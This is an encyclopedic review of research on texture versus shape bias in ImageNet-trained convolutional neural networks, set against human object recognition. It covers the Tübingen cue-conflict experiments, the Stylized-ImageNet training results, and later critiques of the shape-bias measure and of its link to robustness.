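# The Bethge group's texture-bias and human-comparison findings: criticisms, replies and revisions

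## What the Tübingen group claimed and how it measured it

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at the University of Tübingen in Germany asked people and artificial neural networks to name the object in a picture, to find out whether the networks reached their answers the way people do. They concluded that the networks did not. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small learned filters across the whole image and combine the results, layer by layer, to identify what the image contains. Most of them had been trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Such networks had already caught up with people on ordinary photographs.

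Matthias Bethge, a professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning and director of the Tübingen AI Center, led the work with Felix Wichmann, a specialist in measuring human vision, and Wieland Brendel, a machine-learning researcher. Robert Geirhos, then a doctoral student, was first author of most of the papers. The group's first main claim was that people recognise objects in distorted images much more reliably than CNNs do, and make different mistakes. Its second was that CNNs trained on ImageNet identify objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, whereas people identify them by shape.

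Both claims went against the common view that a CNN recognises a car by detecting edges and combining them into parts such as wheels, and then into the whole car. Some neuroscientists were using these networks as models of human object recognition. If a network and a person get the same score in different ways, the score is only weak evidence that the network is a good model. Other researchers have since tested both claims, narrowed them in places and disputed what they mean.

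### Distorted images

The group's first comparison, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), tested people and the networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16 on greyscale images, low contrast, random noise and a newer kind of distortion. The networks did better than people on clean colour photographs, which people saw for a fifth of a second, but people did better on noisy images. When the researchers shifted each pixel at random by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, people's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 75.1%, while VGG-16's fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, GoogLeNet's from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%.

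A year later Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials, with five or six observers for most distortions. Observers chose among 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. The researchers grouped the networks' finer ImageNet categories under the same 16 headings, so that a German shepherd counted as a dog. The distortions were these:

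- removing colour, or replacing each colour with its opposite
- lowering the contrast
- blurring the image, or keeping only its fine detail
- rotating it
- adding random noise to the pixels
- two changes to the image's spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine waves of light and dark that make it up: shifting the waves at random, or giving every image the same average strength at each frequency
- three versions of the "eidolon" distortion, which pushes an image's local structure out of place by a controlled amount

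The networks this time were ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. They matched people on the two colour changes. People led by a small margin on low contrast and both frequency changes, and by a larger one on noise, blur, fine detail, rotation and all three eidolon versions. So "people are more robust" holds for most of the changes but not all. The 2017 experiment gives an idea of the largest gap for one of the eidolon versions. At a medium strength, people were right on 75.3% of images and the networks, on average, on 38.3%.

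The mistakes differed as well. People who could no longer make out the object spread their guesses over the 16 categories. The networks drifted towards a few. ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly every image with strong noise, whatever the image contained, and "dog" or "bird" for images with shifted frequencies. The researchers measured the drift by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

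where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to category i. Evenly spread answers over 16 categories give 4 bits, and a single answer repeated every time gives 0. People stayed close to 4 bits, while the networks' entropy sank as the distortion grew. The favoured category changed from network to network and from distortion to distortion, and it did not simply follow how common the categories were in the training photographs.

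To test whether training on distorted images would help, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50, a standard CNN, from scratch on one distortion each. Each network beat people by a wide margin on its own distortion, but on other distortions the training sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt. The most extreme case involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person: uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other. Even networks trained on eight kinds of image scored only 11% to 14% on the type of noise left out of their training, while a network trained only on that noise scored above 70%.

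ResNet-50 can cope with heavy noise once it has trained on it, so the architecture does not lack the capacity. But what it learned was tied to the statistics of the particular noise. The researchers left open whether the architecture, the training data or the training method caused this. In the 2017 paper they had guessed that a network may treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. They also argued against the suggestion that people did better simply because they had seen plenty of rain and fog, since people were also well ahead on eidolon distortions, which hardly anyone has practice with.

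### Recognition from small patches

The idea that texture might explain some of this came partly from other work in the same group. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built the BagNet, a ResNet-50 in which they replaced many of the filters that span 3×3 positions with filters that cover only one, so that each unit receives information from only a small square of the image. The BagNet computes the evidence for each category in each square, averages it over the image, and picks the category with the highest average. The arrangement of the squares makes no difference, so an image of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of an actual bicycle.

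The network still did well on ImageNet. Using squares of 17×17 pixels from images 224 pixels across, it ranked the correct category among its top five answers 80.5% of the time, about the level of AlexNet. With squares of 33×33 pixels, it did so 87.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

So a network can do well on ImageNet without using information about how an object's parts fit together. This does not prove that ordinary networks work this way, but Brendel and Bethge found signs that they do, most clearly in VGG-16. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% when they scrambled photographs into texture-like images that people found hard to recognise. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts of the image. Small patches can also contain local shape as well as texture, and much of the BagNets' evidence came from the edges of objects and from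 the eyes and legs of animals.

### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first removed texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had been trained on photographs, so they may have failed because the images were unfamiliar, regardless of how much they used shape. To avoid this confound, the group designed its main experiment, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2019, around images in which shape and texture indicate different objects.

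They began with 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. Animal textures were usually close-ups of fur or skin. Textures for manufactured objects were often crowds of the same object, such as rows of bottles, because the paper defines a texture as any region whose statistics stay the same throughout. The researchers replaced any picture that one of the four tested networks misclassified. Otherwise, a failure to answer "elephant" might just mean that the network did not recognise that piece of elephant skin.

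The group then used style transfer, which adjusts pixels step by step until the picture has the layout of one image and the local visual statistics of another. This produced cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. In the paper's best-known example, a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

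The researchers made 1,280 images, five for each of the 16 × 16 pairings of shape and texture categories. In 80 of them, shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle covered in bicycles. The analysis excluded these, leaving 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

Ten people took part in the main experiment. Each trial went as follows:

1. A small square appeared for 300 milliseconds to fix the person's gaze.
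2. The image appeared for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of strong noise replaced it for another 200 milliseconds. This "mask" cuts short the later stages of visual processing, in which signals travel back from higher to lower areas of the brain. The networks have no such feedback, and the researchers wanted a fair comparison.
4. A screen with 16 icons, one per category, appeared for 1,500 milliseconds, and the person clicked on one.

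The researchers asked people to click on the object they saw and told them that no answer was right or wrong. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The four networks received the same images, and the researchers again mapped the networks' ImageNet answers to the 16 categories.

The score is called shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape category for 20, the texture category for 60 and some third category for the other 20. Its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60), or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 20 other answers. A score below 50% is a texture bias. The score measures how often the network gives the shape category when it gives one of the two, but not how often it gives one of the two. This omission later drew objections.

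| Observer | Shape share | Texture share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks favour texture, while people strongly favour shape. AlexNet, the oldest of the four, is fairly close to an even split, so "strongly biased towards texture" describes VGG-16 and ResNet-50 much better.

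### Changing the training data

The BagNet result suggested that networks rely on texture because local patches are enough to do well on ImageNet, so a network trained on it has little need to learn anything harder. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. They called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A lemur keeps its outline but may now have the texture of a watercolour, so texture no longer predicts the category. They used a different, faster method of style transfer from the one used for the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by getting used to one technique.

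The group used BagNets to check that stylizing the images had removed their original textures. A BagNet limited to 9×9-pixel squares had a top-five accuracy of 70.0% when trained and tested on ImageNet, and 10.0% when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet. The full ResNet-50's accuracy fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 82.6% on ImageNet, whereas one trained on ImageNet reached only 16.4% on Stylized-ImageNet.

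Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, with no change to the architecture. The researchers concluded that the texture bias of current CNNs was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They added that the more shape-based networks coped better with distortions, which would connect the group's two claims. Later training experiments tested this connection.

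Some later critics attack the stronger claim that CNNs rely on texture because of their architecture. Geirhos and colleagues said close to the opposite, and their experiment supports them in that an architecture that can reach a shape bias of 81% is not bound to texture. The architecture could still have a weaker influence, since a network might favour texture whenever the data allow it and still learn shape when they do not. Attributing the bias to ImageNet may also be too narrow, because in one of the paper's own comparisons a network trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection, had a similar texture bias.

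### Controls and cautions

People might have read the task as a question about shape, so the researchers ran it again with two new groups of ten. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. Those told to ignore shape and click on the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias, which misreading the original neutral instruction cannot easily explain.

As a further control, to check whether the results depended on style transfer, the researchers cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures, so that a cat's outline might contain elephant skin, and showed these to 32 people. People again favoured shape. The networks' texture bias was weaker than on the style-transfer images, so the size of that bias depends partly on how the conflicting images are made. The researchers thought the silhouette images were harder to interpret because they separate shape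 from texture less cleanly.

They also noted that many of the style-transfer images were hard for both people and networks. A computer had made them from randomly paired pictures, and a substantial fraction of answers named neither the shape nor the texture category. The 95.9% figure for people therefore covers only the images on which they chose one of the two, and is not an accuracy rate.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) placed the group's work on texture bias within a wider idea. It defined a "shortcut" as a decision rule that scores well on test images resembling the training images but fails on out-of-distribution images, which differ from them systematically. In a toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Texture can also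 be a shortcut, they argued, because a network can use it to classify most ImageNet photographs correctly but will misclassify a cat with elephant skin.

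## Training experiments on the cause and the benefits of texture bias

The 2019 Stylized-ImageNet experiment traced texture bias to the training data, but not to any particular part of it. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith's *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) varied ordinary ImageNet training one part at a time and measured the resulting networks' shape bias on the Tübingen cue-conflict images. Other groups tested the 2019 paper's further claim that a stronger shape bias makes networks more robust to distorted images.

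### Whether shape is harder to learn

If shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture, they might favour texture whatever data they are trained on. To test whether it is harder, Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting shape and texture, once to classify the shape and once to classify the texture. They varied the share of training images used from 5% to 100% to see how much data each task needed.

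They used three sets of images. The first was the Tübingen cue-conflict set. The second was ImageNet photographs, each altered by one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog or motion blur, and the kind of corruption counted as the "texture". The third used figures devised by the psychologist David Navon, in which many small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of small S's.

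Both networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. The letters give the cleanest comparison, because the best possible score is known and is the same for both tasks. AlexNet needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letters than the small ones. In the other two sets, nobody knows how much shape or texture information survives in the images, so a difference in accuracy is harder to interpret. However, the letters' "texture" is itself a small shape, so this test compares large shapes with small ones more than shape with surface pattern.

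### Crops, colours and noise

Networks in standard ImageNet training rarely receive whole photographs. Each time the training program uses a photograph, it cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the image and resizes it to 224×224 pixels, which gives the network more varied examples. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain only fur and part of an ear, but it is still labeled "cat". Most crops contain fur and few contain the full outline, so texture becomes a more reliable clue than shape. Geirhos and colleagues had followed this standard practice.

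Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained on centre crops, which always take the middle of the photograph and usually keep most of the main object. ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with centre crops. AlexNet, VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet v2 also had a higher shape bias with centre crops. Random cropping therefore explains some of the texture bias, but ResNet-50's shape bias was still far below 50% without it. Switching to centre crops also lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 70.7%.

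The researchers then altered the look of the training photographs. They reasoned that most photographs in large collections show well-lit scenes, whereas people see objects in all sorts of light. Applied alone to half of the training examples, random noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating the photographs by quarter turns had no effect. The next experiment added the useful changes one after another:

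| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
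| + changes to 75% of examples instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + training three times as long | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape match and texture match are the percentages of all cue-conflict images on which the network names the shape category or the texture category. Shape bias is a ratio, so it would rise even if a network only gave fewer texture answers. In this experiment the final network also recognised the shape much more often. Shape match more than tripled, texture match halved, and the share of answers naming neither category stayed near 40%.

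The larger crops brought the biggest single gain in shape bias, 12.6 percentage points. Most of the loss in ImageNet accuracy came with that step and the two after it, while colour distortion and blur did not reduce it. On hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet categories, most of the improvement came from colour distortion alone. The last two steps added 13.5 points of shape bias but did not improve accuracy on sketches, an early sign that shape bias and sketch accuracy need not rise together.

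These results confirm the 2019 finding that one architecture can favour either texture or shape. They also show that some of the bias Geirhos and colleagues attributed to ImageNet comes from how researchers crop its photographs. A network can reach a shape bias above 50% without training on photographs redrawn as paintings. Training on Stylized-ImageNet produced a higher shape bias, 81%, but that network reached only 60.2% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In Hermann and colleagues' comparison, the two methods lose about the same amount of accuracy for a given shape bias.

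### Architecture, training objective and hidden layers

Architecture had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues tested 16 networks that do well on ImageNet, and all favoured texture. So did three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, which had shape biases from 14.9% to 36.7%. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, left the shape bias about the same (20.2% against 23.2%).

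Texture bias might also have come from training networks to name 1,000 categories. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, and telling apart breeds with similar outlines may require attention to fur. The researchers therefore tried objectives that use no category labels during the main training. When ResNet-50 learned to detect how far a photograph had been rotated, its shape bias was 32.3%, against 21.9% for ordinary training. Almost all of this difference came from fewer texture answers, since shape match rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%. Training with SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar internal responses to differently altered copies of a photograph, produced a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained on category labels with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the objective.

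The comparison may understate the effect of the training objective. To get category answers from these networks, the researchers had to train a final classifier on ImageNet. One of the paper's reviewers at NeurIPS (2020) pointed out that this stage used ordinary random crops, which could push every network back towards texture. Another reviewer questioned a sentence in the abstract that attributed the difference between people and CNNs to data and not to "internal workings", since a training objective is arguably one of those workings. The published abstract uses the weaker wording "not primarily".

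Hermann and colleagues also looked for shape information inside networks that favour texture. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after ImageNet training and trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture category of cue-conflict images from a hidden layer's activity. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape on 77.9% of images and the texture on 65.6%. Using a layer near the end of ResNet-50, they identified the shape on 66.2% and the texture on 80.9%. They identified shape less accurately from the layers after these.

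The 2019 paper described ImageNet training as producing a "texture-based representation". This description fits the networks' decisions, but their hidden layers contain a good deal of information about shape that has little influence on those decisions.

### Whether shape bias makes networks robust

The full title of the 2019 paper ends with the claim that "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness". Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that noise, rain and snow easily disrupt an object's texture but leave its shape fairly intact. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on nearly all the distortions from their 2018 study except blur. They suggested that reliance on shape could also explain why people cope well with distorted images.

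The same paper's appendix reports a less favourable result on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to images at five strengths. A network's score, the mean corruption error, is its errors divided by AlexNet's and averaged over the corruptions, so lower is better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on clean photographs | Mean corruption error |
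|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet only | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylized images was no more robust on this benchmark than the ordinary one. It did better on noise, snow and low contrast, but worse on most kinds of blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression. Its accuracy on clean photographs was much lower to begin with, so corruption reduced its accuracy less relative to that starting point. The clear improvement in robustness came from training on stylized and ordinary images together.

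The same thing happened when the researchers used the networks as the basis for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. On the Pascal VOC benchmark, the standard score was 70.7 with ordinary training, 70.6 with stylized images only and 74.0 with both. If shape bias had caused the improvement, the network trained only on stylized images should have gained the most.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two explanations more directly. Stylizing a photograph makes texture a poor clue, but it also exposes the network to a wide variety of colours and surfaces. To increase shape bias without that variety, Mummadi and colleagues used edge maps, black-and-white images that keep only an object's contours.

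The researchers trained a small network, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet categories. They trained each version first on its own kind of image and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All versions reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, which removes the difference in starting accuracy that complicates the 2019 figures. The researchers counted shape and texture answers on the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture categories were both among the 20, and measured average accuracy on the 15 corruptions.

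| Images used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network, trained on stylized edge maps laid over the original photographs, gave only 22 shape answers. When the researchers cut photographs into a 4×4 grid and shuffled the pieces, the edge-map network lost more accuracy than the one trained on stylized photographs. This second measure supported the ranking of the networks by shape answers. The researchers found much the same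 pattern with 200 categories and with ResNet-50 and two other architectures.

Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization improves robustness because it trains the network on heavily varied versions of real photographs, a strong form of data augmentation, and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Taking styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

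The experiment is good evidence that giving more shape answers does not by itself make a network robust, but weaker evidence that every version of the shape hypothesis is wrong. A network trained on edge maps may depend on thin, sharp lines, which blur and noise damage badly. A network that relied on coarse outlines might be more robust.

A further test fits Hermann and colleagues' finding about hidden layers. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the numbers that scale and shift the filters' responses. Retraining on stylized photographs raised its shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400, and retraining on blurred photographs raised its accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. The filters already responded to useful features, but those features had little weight in the original network.

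Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for the link across a much wider range of training methods. They ran the same tests on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training and had used no images beyond ImageNet. Across all 48, shape bias did not reliably predict accuracy on corrupted images. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81% and classified 39.8% of corrupted images correctly, against 21% and 41.1% for the standard network. A network trained with a newer general-purpose recipe had a stronger texture bias than the standard network, with a shape bias of 17%, but classified 50.0% of them correctly. The most accurate network on this test, at 59.5%, was trained with two strong augmentation methods and had a shape bias of 52%.

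Among networks without adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to cause mistakes, shape bias had a moderate positive correlation with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylized images, as might be expected, since these images lack the textures of the original photographs. Among adversarially trained networks, resistance to deliberate attacks peaked at a shape bias near 50%. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose.

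Comparing trained networks cannot establish what caused their robustness, and Gavrikov and Keuper noted that their data could neither prove nor rule out a causal effect of shape bias. They said shape bias might still help in combination with other properties. But their results show that shape bias alone is not a general predictor of robustness, even among networks with the same architecture.

### Imitating the development of human sight

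More recent training studies are based on how poorly infants see. A newborn's vision is blurred, with pale colours and little sensitivity to faint contrast, and takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade training images, heavily at first and then gradually less. Each pass through the training images represented a fixed number of months of human life.

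They imitated three kinds of development:

- For sharpness, they blurred the images.
- For colour, they mixed each image with a grey copy of itself.
- For contrast, they split each image into waves of light and dark and deleted all the waves weaker than a threshold, which they lowered as the simulated age rose. The strongest waves mostly carry the overall layout of a scene, while many of the weak ones carry fine texture.

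On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0% with ordinary training. One version of the developmental training raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A more extreme version reached a shape bias of 90%, close to that of people, but with lower accuracy. A large increase in shape bias therefore need not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, as it had in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. The categories may be part of the reason, because ecoset labels dogs simply as "dog", while ImageNet labels them by breed.

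Lu and colleagues also trained networks on each kind of development separately. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, blur alone 41%, and all three together 85%. When they shuffled the stages, so that the network received the same range of degraded images in random order, shape bias was lower than with the natural order. This suggests that the order increases shape bias beyond the effect of ordinary data augmentation.

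The developmental training also roughly doubled the networks' accuracy on images distorted by strong noise, blur and weather effects. Contrast development again contributed the most. This is consistent with shape bias causing robustness, but also with contrast training producing both effects independently. The networks had trained on blurred and filtered images, so some of their robustness may come from experience with degraded input. Separating these explanations would require changing the shape bias while holding that experience constant, which the experiments that vary one kind of development at a time do not do.

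The same difficulty affects *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* by Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2026. They trained networks without category labels on videos of single objects, which went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp as training progressed. They also trained the networks to respond similarly to neighbouring frames, which usually show the same object from a slightly different angle. Each of these changes made object recognition more robust, alone or combined. Comparing them can show which changes help, but not whether they help by making the networks rely more on shape.

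Lu and colleagues' tests also raised a doubt about the shape-bias score itself. They used a benchmark of scenes whose elements together form the outline of an unrelated object, such as a city whose buildings and streets form the shape of a cat. Their most shape-biased network named the hidden shape in 36.2% of these images, and an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 8.7%. A ResNet-50 trained on stylized images did so in only 14.3%, although this training method yields some of the highest scores on the cue-conflict test.

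## Tests of whether the cue-conflict images measure texture bias

Most of the training experiments judged networks by how they classified the 2019 cue-conflict images. Whether those classifications reveal a texture bias depends on what the images contain and how the classifications are scored. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the original experiment and replaced it with one in which shape and texture never conflict.

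### Objections to the images and the icons

Their first objection is that style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour as well as texture, so an image with the shape of a boat and the texture of chairs contains parts of chairs. Geirhos and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2019, noting that a texture can contain local shapes, such as the individual bottles in a crowd of bottles. A network that answers "chair" may be responding to chair legs, which most people would call shape. The network is still using local detail rather than the boat's outline, but "texture" may be the wrong word for some of that detail.

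The second objection is that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, which was white in the original images. CNNs add up evidence from all parts of an image, so the larger textured area favours the texture category. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on versions of the images with the background texture masked out. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as training on stylized photographs raises it on the unmasked images. So the background accounts for a good part of the measured texture bias, though probably not all of it, since the networks still showed a weaker texture bias in the 2019 control with texture-filled silhouettes on white.

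Third, the icons that people clicked on were silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues suspect that this nudged people towards matching outlines, especially when they were unsure. The 2019 texture-instruction control weakens part of this objection, because people who were told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias. If the icons had only swayed undecided people towards shape, a direct instruction should have swayed them back towards texture. But the control used the same icons, so people looking for elephant skin still had to click on the outline of an elephant. Repeating the experiment with written labels would show whether the icons contributed to the shape bias. Burgert and colleagues used written labels in their own experiment, but not with cue-conflict images.

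People may also have had trouble recognising the textures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. In 2019 people had recognised almost all the texture pictures before style transfer, so style transfer seems to make the textures hard to recognise.

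Geirhos and colleagues took the texture-instruction control to show that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape, but some participants may simply have been unable to identify the texture. This difficulty could also have inflated the 95.9% shape share in the main experiment.

### Weakening one cue at a time

For their own experiment, Burgert and colleagues chose 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. They used feature suppression, which weakens one kind of information and measures how far accuracy falls. Each photograph had five versions:

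- the original
- cut into a 3×3 grid and shuffled, to break up global shape (the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts)
- cut into a 6×6 grid and shuffled, to break up local shape (the contours of the parts) as well
- smoothed with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine surface detail but keeps strong edges, to weaken texture
- converted to greyscale

Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph. The timing and the noise mask were the same as in 2019. Participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of 16 category names or clicked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

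| Observer | Texture weakened | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Fine shuffling reduced the standard ResNet-50's accuracy far more than the texture filter did, and the filter reduced it slightly more than coarse shuffling did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, 88% lost more accuracy from the fine shuffling than from the filter. The exceptions included corn, guacamole and zebra, which have distinctive surfaces.

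Modern training, with a longer schedule and stronger augmentation, more than doubled what ResNet-50 retained under fine shuffling, but EfficientNet, another CNN with modern training, did no better than the standard ResNet-50. CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, came within a few points of people on every measure. It is a vision transformer rather than a CNN, so it splits the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Burgert and colleagues point out that some augmentation methods, such as blanking out squares of the training photographs, resemble the shuffling, so some of the gains may also come from familiarity.

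Shuffling also creates edges that were not in the photograph. To check their effect, the researchers drew the grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on these and 7% on shuffled photographs. The artificial edges could therefore explain up to half of the loss at that grid size, although the lines also interrupt some real contours.

### Preference, dependence and sensitivity

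The titles of the 2019 and 2025 papers contradict each other, but the experiments measured different things. The cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree. Feature suppression measures dependence, which is how much accuracy the network loses when one cue is weak or missing. Sensitivity, a third property, is how well the network can identify an object from one cue alone.

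A network that can recognise a dog by either its fur or its outline, but always uses the fur when the two conflict, would have a shape bias of 0% on cue-conflict images. This is the strongest possible preference for texture, but the network would not depend on texture, because if a filter removed the fur from a photograph, it would use the outline and lose no accuracy. Real networks may be partly like this, since Hermann and colleagues found plenty of shape information in the hidden layers of networks that favour texture.

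So the 80% that ResNet-50 retained after filtering does not show that it lacks a texture bias in the 2019 sense. The comparison between the cues is also uneven. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each signal remained, using local contrast and fine detail for texture and the similarity of edges for shape. The filter left 52% of the texture signal, while the 6×6 shuffling left 18% of the shape signal. Removing four-fifths of the shape signal would probably lower performance more than removing half of the texture signal, even if the network used both cues equally. They did not measure the 3×3 shuffling, so it is unknown whether it matched the filter more closely.

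Burgert and colleagues conclude, more carefully, that CNNs are not *inherently* biased towards texture. The 2019 paper had already attributed the bias to the training data rather than the networks' design. Burgert and colleagues' other experiments fit that account, since what the networks relied on varied with the images they had to classify. ResNet-50s trained on satellite images lost much more performance under the texture filter than those trained on ordinary photographs, and most of those trained on medical images depended heavily on colour.

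*Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is the closest thing to a reply. It compares cue conflict and cue suppression on the same simple, tightly controlled images, and finds that standard CNNs consistently favor texture over global shape when the two compete. It attributes much of the disagreement to flawed methods and to researchers mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. On this view, ResNet-50 can depend heavily on local contours, as Burgert and colleagues found, and still make little use of the whole outline.

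### Scoring shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues mainly criticise the shape-bias score for being a ratio. A network that gives the shape category on 8% of images and the texture category on 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that gives them on 80% and 20%, although the second network recognises ten times as much. Hermann and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting shape match and texture match separately, but many later studies report only the ratio.

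They also object to how the test limits the networks' answers. If a network's most probable category is rabbit and its second is cat, the test records "cat", because rabbit is not one of the test's 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let the CNNs answer from all of ImageNet's categories, the networks named the shape on an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%. With only the 16 categories, the figures were 20% and 30%.

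The limited list therefore makes the networks look much better at recognising these images than they are. It matters less for the comparison with people, who also had only 16 options. It also makes little difference to ResNet-50's shape bias, which is 22% with the limited list and 18% or 19% with the full one.

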